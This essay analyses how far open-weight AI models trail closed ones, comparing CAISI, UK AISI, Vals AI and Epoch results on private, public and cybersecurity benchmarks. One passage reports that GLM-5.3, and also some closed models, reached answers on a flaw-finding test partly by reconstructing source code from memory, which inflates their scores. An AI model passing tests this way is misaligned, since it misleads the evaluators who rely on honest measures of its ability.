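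This result also makes the low point in January 2025 harder to interpret. The analysis records a lag of 4.3 months for that month where R1 matched o1-preview, but nothing at the WeirdML levels that the o1 models had reached and R1 had not. When an open model later crossed those levels, the team would have recorded a lag of more than 11 months at that point, if they accepted the data point. Some of the rise since January 2025 may therefore come from the harder part of the catch-up with o1 being recorded later, though the post doesn't show how much.

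A later analysis, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), finds the opposite trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras and choose about four defining benchmarks for each. They set the best score in each era to 100, average the results into a composite, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first important closed model. In the reasoning era, the May 2025 version of R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

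With only three eras, the result depends heavily on the choice of starting model. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship at the time, scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same composite, and open models took six months to pass it, with GLM-5.2. Counting from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time would have fallen from 8.5 months to 6 rather than halving. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than keeping up with the frontier, because closed developers can extend their lead in the meantime without changing the measured time. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, the best closed models on Epoch AI's index were already considerably stronger.

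The subject of the tests probably explains more of the disagreement. The agent-era benchmarks cover software engineering, web research and other computer work, and Doubleword found open-weight models catching up fastest in coding. Cloutier and colleagues picked newer benchmarks to limit memorization, but they included DeepSWE, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did much worse on MaxxBench's changed versions of its tasks. That comparison included no closed model. Cloutier and colleagues warn that developers can raise public scores by training on close imitations of the tasks. They also say that K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their composite, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software around it.

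### Kimi K3 on newer private tests

The 17-benchmark analysis came out too early to include Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights on 27 July, eleven days after launching it. The best evidence of how K3 does outside public tests is the set of results Gradient collected between 23 and 28 July, mostly from Vals AI, which writes its own tests with specialists.

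K3 was nearly level with the best closed models on the overall Vals Index, at 74.7% against 75.1% for Claude Fable 5 and 74.8% for Claude Opus 5. The separate tests differ much more:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| CorpFin v2 (finding answers in long credit agreements) | 71.6% | 71.8% (Fable 5) |
| Legal Research Bench | 44.2% | 55.3% (Opus 5) |
| Vibe Code Bench (building web apps) | 3rd of 76 | Not given |
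| MedCode (medical billing codes) | 18th of 76 | 1st (Opus 5) |
| MortgageTax | 33rd of 90 | 1st (Opus 5) |

Gradient calls Vals AI's data sets private, but its list of results includes SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are public. K3's 93.4% on that benchmark therefore doesn't belong in this comparison.

Overfitting to public benchmarks can't be the only reason that open models do worse on private ones, because K3 didn't fall behind on all of these tests. It matched Fable 5 on credit agreements and came third at building web apps, while its large deficits were in law, medicine and tax. K3 showed the same pattern on Artificial Analysis's test of factual accuracy, answering 70.1% of software engineering questions correctly but only about 38% in law, health and business. Gradient argues that developers can train cheaply on tasks whose results a computer can check, while training professional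 judgement requires expensive human experts, whom closed developers can better afford. Gradient invests in companies that would benefit if this were true, but the scores show the pattern whether or not its explanation is right.

Converting these results into a lag in months would require the scores of older closed models, which Gradient doesn't give, but the ranks offer a rough clue. On MortgageTax, 32 entries scored higher than K3, probably including many closed models released months earlier, so K3 may have been far behind in that field. On credit agreements, it was almost certainly no more than a few months behind. The average lag on private benchmarks therefore depends heavily on which fields they cover.

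K3's weights could not be downloaded before 27 July, so Vals AI had to run any earlier test through a hosted service, most likely Moonshot's own. Poor hosting is therefore an unlikely reason for K3's low scores in law and tax. Moonshot may also have received the private questions, which matters more for later versions of Kimi than for K3.

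## CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro on unpublished tasks

The LessWrong analysis had to combine scores from many testers who used different settings. CAISI avoided this problem in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by running every model itself, with the same token budgets and agent software (the harness). It tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May.

The suite had nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI committed to the suite in advance so that it could not choose benchmarks by their results. It describes two of the nine, PortBench and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, as held-out and uncontaminated. The other seven are public.

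CAISI then used the one-parameter version of item response theory to give each model a single ability score, weighting all fields equally and all benchmarks within a field equally. The fit also included older results, covering 16 benchmarks and 35 models in all. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. CAISI put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which gives a lag of eight months, compared with two months on DeepSeek's own figures.

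Sampling error can't explain a difference of six months, and the choice of tests matters much more. CAISI's 95% interval for V4 Pro is plus or minus 28 points. If GPT-5 scored about 800, then Opus 4.6, released six months later, scored about 200 points higher. At that rate, 28 points is less than a month of progress.

### The scores on each test

The last column of the table converts the percentages into points on CAISI's scale, on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. On PortBench, for example, Opus 4.6 scored 60% (odds of 1.5) and V4 Pro scored 44% (odds of 0.79). The ratio of these odds is 1.91, so the gap is 400 × log₁₀(1.91), or about 112 points.

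| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | V4 Pro against Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% | −120 |
| PortBench (held-out) | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% | −112 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% | −103 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% | −48 |
| GPQA Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% | −20 |
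| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% | +18 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% | +41 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% | +74 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% | +180 |

V4 Pro is more than 100 points behind Opus 4.6 on both held-out tests, but at most about 50 behind on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. It beats Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience, a set of hard science questions from OpenAI, and on all three sets of competition mathematics. Overfitting to public tests would produce this pattern, but the point figures are less precise than they look.

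V4 Pro's 180-point lead on OTIS-AIME-2025, for example, comes from scoring 97% instead of 92% on 30 problems, a difference of one and a half problems. GPT-5.5 solved all 30, which makes its odds of success infinite, so its lead can't be expressed in points. The mathematics results mostly show that all three models can solve nearly all such problems.

PortBench has a different problem, which is that it gives partial credit. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that each task's score is the percentage of hidden test cases that the model's rewritten program passes. A model that passed 44% of the test cases for every program would score the same as one that rewrote 44% of the programs perfectly and failed every test on the rest. The odds calculation is meant for tasks that a model either solves or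 fails, so the 112 points are only a rough comparison. CAISI left PortBench out of its cost comparison because of this scoring, and its V4 Pro evaluation doesn't explain how the partial scores entered the ability estimate.

The overall gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 is 199 points, larger than the gap on any single test. This is probably because a test's overall percentage understates differences in ability when its tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose a model solves 90% of a test's easy half and 10% of its hard half, or 50% overall. A model that is 200 points stronger has about 3.2 times the odds on every task, so it solves 97% of the easy half and 26% of the hard half, or 61% overall. Calculating the gap from 50% and 61% would give about 80 points instead of 200.

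CAISI's task-by-task fit largely avoids this problem, but the table doesn't. The size of the distortion depends on how varied each test's tasks are, and differences in that variety could alone explain some of the contrast between PortBench and SWE-bench Verified.

### Where the eight months come from

A property of the one-parameter model helps to show which tests produce the overall gap. The ability that best fits model *i*'s results is the one for which

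Σ wⱼ xᵢⱼ = Σ wⱼ pᵢⱼ

where xᵢⱼ is 1 if the model solved task *j* and 0 if it did not, wⱼ is the task's weight, and pᵢⱼ is the chance of success that the formula gives. The left side is the weighted number of tasks the model solved, and the right side rises with ability. Two models that attempted the same tasks will therefore rank in the order of their weighted averages, whichever tasks they solved.

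The averages below apply CAISI's weights to the scores in the table. They leave out the older benchmarks in CAISI's fit, so they only approximate its method.

| Tests included | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 63 | 71 | 8 |
| Without the two held-out tests | 71 | 75 | 4 |
| Without the held-out tests and the hacking set | 84 | 85 | 1 |
| The two held-out tests only | 45 | 62 | 17 |

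Removing the two held-out tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, halves the difference. Also removing the hacking benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, leaves V4 Pro practically level with Opus 4.6, about where DeepSeek's own figures put it. These three benchmarks therefore account for almost all of the six-month gap between CAISI's estimate and DeepSeek's.

ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, so it carries a fifth of the total weight, as much as the three mathematics sets combined.

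The eight-month lag is thus an average over public and private tests, most of them public. If overfitting raised V4 Pro's scores on the public tests more than GPT-5's, the true lag on this suite is longer than eight months. But if V4 Pro is simply weak at hacking and abstract puzzles, the lag would be shorter on a suite that gave those fields less weight, even without overfitting.

### Private tests or weak fields

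Software engineering is the only field in which CAISI ran both a public and a held-out test, so it offers the cleanest comparison. V4 Pro is 48 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public test, SWE-bench Verified, and 112 points behind on the held-out test, PortBench, so the gap is 64 points wider on the held-out test.

That 64-point difference is only slightly larger than its standard error. The GLM-5.2 assessment repeats V4 Pro's scores with standard errors of 5.4 percentage points on PortBench and 2.8 on SWE-bench Verified, but gives none for Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6's standard errors are about the same as Opus 4.8's, and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of between 55 and 60 points. The true error may be smaller, since models tend to fail on the same tasks, but one pair of tests is weak evidence.

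The result also depends on which closed model V4 Pro is compared with. The next table gives its deficit against four closed models, in points rounded to the nearest ten.

| Closed model | PortBench (held-out) | SWE-bench Verified (public) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 120 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 | 260 | 70 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 290 | 200 |

V4 Pro does worse relative to Opus 4.8 on the public test, SWE-bench Verified, than on the private one, PortBench. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 79% for Opus 4.6, but its PortBench score was 60.7%, up from just 60%. Anthropic may have made the newer model better at fixing bugs but not at rewriting whole programs, or the public score may be inflated. Either way, the ratio of public to private scores varies among closed models too, so comparing V4 Pro with just one of them is a risky way to estimate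 how inflated its public score is.

The results were similar for GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that CAISI tested in July. Z.ai described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, about the same as V4 Pro and well below Opus 4.6. It trailed Opus 4.6 by about 130 points on PortBench but by under 40 on SWE-bench Verified. It trailed Opus 4.8 by between 130 and 140 points on both.

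The hacking results are evidence that the gap depends on the subject being tested as well as on whether the tasks are public. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. CAISI took them from an Arizona State University platform, and NIST lists the benchmark as public. Developers could have trained on these challenges, yet V4 Pro was almost as far behind Opus 4.6 here as on the held-out tests. However, developers rarely advertise scores on CTF-Archive, so they have little reason to train for it, and its results may be much like those of a private test.

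### Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025

An earlier CAISI evaluation suggests that Chinese open-weight models were weak at hacking even on well-known tests. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November, on eight benchmarks that included neither PortBench nor ARC-AGI-2. For the benchmarks used in both evaluations, the table shows the scores from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* alongside V4 Pro's from the following spring.

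| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Kimi K2 Thinking against GPT-5, in points | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5% | 40.0% | −248 | |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6% | 50.5% | −109 | |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0% | 56.2% | −49 | 74% |
| GPQA | 86.9% | 83.8% | −43 | 90% |
| MMLU-Pro | 89.8% | 89.3% | −9 | |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 87.7% | 83.2% | −63 | |
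| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 91.9% | 84.3% | −130 | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8% | 93.1% | +32 | 96% |

CAISI didn't estimate Kimi K2 Thinking's lag in months. It scored below GPT-5, which was three months older, on seven of the eight tests. It also scored below Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, on both hacking tests and SWE-bench Verified, so it was probably more than five months behind in those fields. It was clearly ahead of Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics sets. The lag already differed by months between fields in this suite, which did not include PortBench or ARC-AGI-2.

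The last column is relevant to the eight-month figure for V4 Pro. The model beat GPT-5's November scores by 50 to 180 points on all four tests that the two suites share, yet CAISI rated the two models about equal overall. If GPT-5's scores had not changed by the spring, V4 Pro must have scored lower than GPT-5 on other tests, most likely the held-out tests and the hacking set.

This comparison matters more than the one with Opus 4.6, because GPT-5 is the closed model that V4 Pro had just matched. It is also less certain, because CAISI may have changed its token budgets or agent software between the two evaluations, and SWE-bench Verified scores are sensitive to both. GPT-5's scores on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond would resolve this uncertainty, but the V4 Pro evaluation doesn't give them.

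### A lag from the held-out tests alone

CAISI published no separate lag for the two held-out tests, and its scores are consistent with a wide range of lags. Opus 4.6 beat V4 Pro on both tests and came out about two and a half months earlier, so the lag was at least that long. The full lag depends on how fast closed models were improving before February 2026.

GPT-5.5 scored about 150 points higher on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months earlier, a gain of 60 points a month. At that pace, V4 Pro's 112-point deficit would add about two months to those two and a half, for a lag of roughly four and a half. But on CAISI's overall scale, scores rose about three times as fast from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5 as from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. If PortBench scores also rose only a third as fast before February, the lag would be about eight and a half months. The same calculation for ARC-AGI-2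 gives a lag of about five months at the fast pace and nine and a half at the slow one.

The range of four and a half to nine and a half months includes CAISI's overall figure of eight months and is consistent with the five to nine months that Ihle and a commenter estimated for V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2. The upper end partly depends on CAISI's own judgment that V4 Pro equals GPT-5, so it doesn't independently support CAISI's figure. CAISI could narrow the range a lot by publishing PortBench scores for the leading closed models of 2025.

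CAISI's next estimate can't do this either. In July it found GLM-5.2 level overall with GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. That is a lag of six months, compared with eight for V4 Pro, but the two figures come from different sets of benchmarks. The nine used in July leave out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had one of its largest deficits, and add a second hacking test. On PortBench, the only held-out capability test left, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro.

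In May, CAISI promised a fuller account of its method and an in-depth description of PortBench. The July assessment provides some of this, with an appendix on item response theory, the PortBench scoring rule and the names of older benchmarks used in the fit, such as Cybench and MMLU-Pro. It still describes PortBench in only one short paragraph, without an example task or the number of tasks.

The standard error of V4 Pro's score puts a rough upper limit on the number of tasks. Task scores between 0 and 100% that average 43.8% can vary only so much, so a standard error of 5.4 points implies about 85 tasks or fewer, assuming one attempt at each. This test, which developers are the least likely to have trained on, is therefore fairly small.

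### A government testing a rival country's models

CAISI is an American agency, and its evaluation found American models ahead of a Chinese one. Hacker News commenter ollin read the results as a sign that DeepSeek tunes its models for public tests, but also offered a less charitable reading, that American models do best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run". ollin's concern was that testers can tilt results by being slower to notice faults in the evaluation of some models, and that a Chinese-led test might well find the opposite, not that CAISI made up scores.

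The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* makes a similar objection. It suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts the widening gap in CAISI's chart with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed roughly constant. But that comparison is about the trend and doesn't show that CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 Pro is wrong.

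CAISI's official role gives some reason for concern. The government has since renamed it, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks assessing "U.S. and adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. It is also the industry's main point of contact in the government. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, leading companies voluntarily work with it to test their most capable models before release. The agency therefore depends on the goodwill of some of the closed developers whose models it compares with Chinese ones.

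But the less charitable reading can explain only a small part of the gap. ollin counts CTF-Archive-Diamond among the private tests, but CAISI lists it as public. The ARC Prize Foundation owns ARC-AGI-2 and can test V4 Pro itself. That leaves PortBench, which has a tenth of the weight. If V4 Pro had matched Opus 4.6 on PortBench, the difference between their weighted averages would have fallen only from about eight points to six.

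Committing to the suite in advance was a safeguard, because it stopped CAISI from dropping the mathematics sets on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6. But the evaluation cites no dated public record of the commitment, so readers have to take CAISI's word for it. When it made the commitment, CAISI also knew from the Kimi K2 Thinking results that Chinese models tended to be weak at hacking, so fixing the suite early doesn't make the choice of fields neutral. And one chart sets the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported beside those from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lags, so the choice of benchmarks in that chart depends on the results, even if the suite doesn't.

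CAISI also checked its set-up by reproducing the score DeepSeek reported on GPQA Diamond, which makes a faulty installation of the model unlikely. But GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions, so the check couldn't reveal a problem with the agent software that CAISI used for PortBench and the hacking challenges, where V4 Pro did badly.

Some of CAISI's findings favor the Chinese models. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it chose for comparison, on five of seven benchmarks. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on both cost and performance. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt written by Z.ai, which raised the model's scores by 5 to 10%. CAISI could easily have left that prompt out if it had wanted to make Chinese models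 look weak.

Outside evidence also suggests that American bias does not explain the eight-month lag. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, and its tests share only the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with CAISI's suite. CAISI has also begun testing Chinese models with the UK government, starting with Kimi K3's hacking skills (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A second tester running PortBench on the same weights would answer ollin's objection more directly.

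## Comparing models within one field: cybersecurity tests

Comparing models within one field helps separate the effect of secret questions from the effect of the subject being tested. If open-weight models trail closed ones by about as many months on unpublished tests of a skill as on public tests, overfitting to the public tests is probably small in that field. Cybersecurity is the best field for this comparison because government institutes have built their own hacking tests and estimated the lag on them several times.

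### UK AISI's tasks and simulated networks

AISI published its first analysis of the lag in July 2026. Part of it uses 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as cryptography or finding a flaw in a program. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 suit people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 apprentices, 19 practitioners, and 8 experts with more than ten years in the field. Each model made five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI compared the average success rates.

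GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2 kept level with its closed counterparts at all four difficulty levels, though the expert result is imprecise because each task at that level is worth 12.5 percentage points.

AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, since extra tokens can help a lot, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unofficial summary of a study that measures hacking skill by task length, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex first succeeded on half of three-hour tasks, then on half of ten-hour tasks when researchers reran its failures with 10 million tokens. The summary puts GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind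 the closed frontier.

AISI's other tests are simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish. The one it describes in most detail, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which puts it just under seven months behind. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking when it came out. V4 Pro therefore lagged by at least seven months on this network, which AISI's headline range of four to seven months doesn't really cover.

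AISI trusts the network result less than the narrow-task results, partly because it has far fewer networks than tasks. Also, a model that stalls partway through a network may lack either the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. GLM-5.2 followed Opus 4.6's progress up to step 11 and then stopped, which fits both explanations.

The lag was longer in 2025. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used outside data on general ability, gave a gap of 4 to 8 months, so open models seem to have been somewhat further behind in hacking than in general. By mid-2026 that difference had mostly disappeared. AISI doesn't name the 2025 models or give a lag for each, so it's hard to tell when the improvement began.

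### The same model on public hacking tests

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the same month, and both of its hacking tests, CTF-Archive and ExploitBench, were public. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, scores how far a model gets in exploiting 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. NIST reports that GLM-5.2's hacking skill was similar to that of the closed model Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. GLM-5.2 had also matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks.

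This agreement is the best evidence that overfitting does not shorten the measured lag in hacking, but it is a loose check because "similar" scores leave room for a few points of inflation. On CTF-Archive, GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the challenges, while Opus 4.6 had solved 46% in CAISI's spring tests. A stricter rule would have matched GLM-5.2 with an older model on that benchmark. AISI also doesn't state in its analysis how many of its 70 tasks outsiders have seen, although developers have much less reason to train for them than for a well-known benchmark.

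Developers may also have had little reason to train for the public hacking tests at that point. Z.ai reported no hacking scores for GLM-5.2 but advertised its coding ability, so the hacking result is weak evidence about inflation in coding scores.

Z.ai changed its approach with GLM-5.3, announced in August. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company reported 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, it reported 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Developers could target both benchmarks with their next models, so public and institute tests may not continue to agree.

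Memory can also help a model on private tests, because many of them use open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 looked for flaws that the testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer, though sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the result is evidence that scores on such tests are inflated to some degree, but not that open models gain more from memory.

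### Kimi K3 against the leading American models

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, and NIST published the results on the 23rd. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench vulnerabilities with a complete exploit, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
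| Average steps completed on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was the strongest open-weight model the institutes had tested at hacking, but it was far behind the best closed models on both the public test and the simulated network. It finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven of ten.

The institutes gave no lag in months, but CAISI's scores from two weeks earlier allow a rough estimate. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 40.7% on ExploitBench, more than K3. GLM-5.2 scored less than K3, and CAISI rated its hacking skill about equal to that of Opus 4.6, released in February. The closed frontier probably passed K3's level between those two releases, three to five months before Moonshot launched K3. The 44-point score gap is so large because closed models improved very quickly after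 April and no open model had yet had time to follow.

This estimate relies on few results. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and K3's overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone. The test settings may also have changed, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier assessment and 24.4% in this one. But a three-point shift would not put K3 ahead of GPT-5.5.

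### Epoch's Cyber ECI

The most recent estimate comes from a hacking version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on this index, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI adds 34 hacking tests to the benchmarks in its general index, which included almost none, and fits the whole collection again. The formula is the logistic one from item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. It multiplies the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty by a slope, which reflects how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. Epoch then keeps the difficulties and slopes fixed and estimates each model's capability again from its hacking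 scores alone. The resulting scale rises at the same overall pace as the general index, so it can't show whether hacking skill is improving faster than other skills, but this doesn't distort a lag measured in months.

Most of the tests in this index that can be identified appear to be public. An earlier version, in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. An unofficial summary on jc-aiwiki names six of them: Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-Bench and AISI's simulated networks. Cybench is a public collection of hacking challenges, and NIST lists ExploitBench as public. Z.ai published its own scores on CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so it must have had access to the tasks. Only AISI's networks are probably private, because the joint assessment of K3 used both public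 and private benchmarks and ExploitBench was the public one. The lag of six to seven months therefore comes mainly from public tests, and any inflation of scores on them would make it too short.

The length of this lag also depends on the date it is counted from, which Lee and Barry's summary doesn't specify. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February, around the time of Opus 4.6. Counting back from the October publication gives March or April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In that case, GLM-5.3 was only four to five months behind when it came out.

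Anthropic's own tests fit the later date better. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily explain. On a private Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks and Opus 4.6, which was about six months older, on none. GLM-5.3 had therefore probably passed Opus 4.6 on unpublished tasks as well. Anthropic sells competing closed models and has warned about the release of GLM-5.3's weights, so it may gain from a result that makes the model look dangerous.

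Irregular's tests are consistent with a longer lag. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the 13 attack scenarios, the best result by an open-weight model, and its progress followed a pattern Irregular first saw in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. If the two models are about equally capable, the lag is eight months, but it is shorter if GLM-5.3 is closer to later closed models.

### Why the trends disagree

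The lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI found on cybersecurity tests is close to the general estimates from public benchmarks, and it shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. But *How far behind are open models* found a longer lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, which had been growing since early 2025.

The two sources probably disagree partly because of their dates. The LessWrong analysis came out in May 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and contained few private results for V4 Pro, so it missed most of the models that narrowed the lag AISI measured. The sources agree much better about 2025, for which AISI's range of 6 to 10 months includes the analysis's private figure. The lag may have grown during 2025 and then shrunk in the spring of 2026, which would make both trends right for their own periods. But AISI gives only one range for January to September 2025, so its figures can't confirm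 the growth.

Perhaps another month of the difference between the estimates comes from how each source decides when an open model has caught up. AISI measures from one release to another, which gives the lag on the day the open model comes out. V4 Pro was five months behind at release, but if it was still the best open model at hacking in June, its lag had grown to almost seven months by the time GLM-5.2 replaced it. GLM-5.2's lag then grew from four months to more than five before Moonshot's planned release of K3's weights in late July. Averaged over every day from April to July, AISI's lag on the narrow tasks is between five and six months. That is still well short of the LessWrong team's 8 to 10 months, although the team also requires an open model to reach a level outright, while AISI accepts comparable performance.

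The field being tested seems to matter more. CAISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking but six months behind overall, and V4 Pro was five months behind on AISI's tasks but eight on CAISI's general suite. Hacking is close to programming, where Doubleword found that open models had caught up fastest. Chinese developers may also be targeting hacking, since Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that they are fine-tuning their open models for cyber tasks. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its results, and open models could be close behind in hacking but far behind in abstract reasoning or law.

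Developers' limits on hacking could make the measured lag look larger or smaller. Closed developers train their models to refuse some requests and add filters that block others. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI had the filters on the American models switched off, but the trained refusals remained. Any task that a closed model refused would make the open models look closer than they are. This matters only if it affects the closed models that are best at hacking. On CTF-Archive, Opus 4.8 scored only two points above Opus 4.6, which could reflect such limits, but GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%, so the closed frontier was still far higher.

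The same filters could also hold open models back. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block it. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Claude Fable. If this effect were strong across Chinese developers, their models should lag further in hacking than in general, but GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking. K3 may be different, since it was nearly level with the best closed models on the Vals Index but far behind them on ExploitBench.

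*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. If GLM-5.3 matched it in August, those defenders had about four months to prepare, while everyone else had only until a comparable model reached them.

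## Ruling out other reasons for low scores on private tests

Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Overfitting to public tests would produce this difference of about four months, but so would several other causes, and the hacking tests showed little sign of overfitting. The calculation used to size overfitting also works for most of these causes. If the closed frontier gains 2 points a month, as in the earlier invented example, a cause that explains all four months must lower open models' scores relative to closed models' by about 8 points on private tests and not at all on public ones.

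### Poor hosting

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so most testers pay a hosting company to run them. The developer's own service would be the natural choice, but it often guarantees less data security than other hosts do, according to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*. Testers with secret questions may therefore avoid it, as those who run WeirdML, METR's test and FrontierMath do. If the host they choose runs the model badly, the model loses points on the private test that it would not lose on a public one, and the lag measured on private tests looks longer than it is.

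Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond, changing only the host. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives the results for GLM-4.6, an earlier Z.ai model, on 15 hosts. The model scored around 80% on Together and Fireworks but below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud. A 40-point loss would be several times larger than needed to explain the four months.

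Careful testers probably lose much less than that. In this experiment, Epoch AI marked a question wrong if the host still returned an error after three retries, which it doesn't normally do for its published scores. Both of the worst hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and Mancer also rejected requests for exceeding its rate limits. A tester who reads the logs would notice these faults, but others are easier to miss. Some hosts cut off replies at fewer tokens than they advertised, and Amazon Bedrock, reached through the routing service OpenRouter, ran gpt-oss-120b at the same reasoning effort whichever level Epoch requested. Hosts also ran new models worse than established ones, and testers most want scores for new models.

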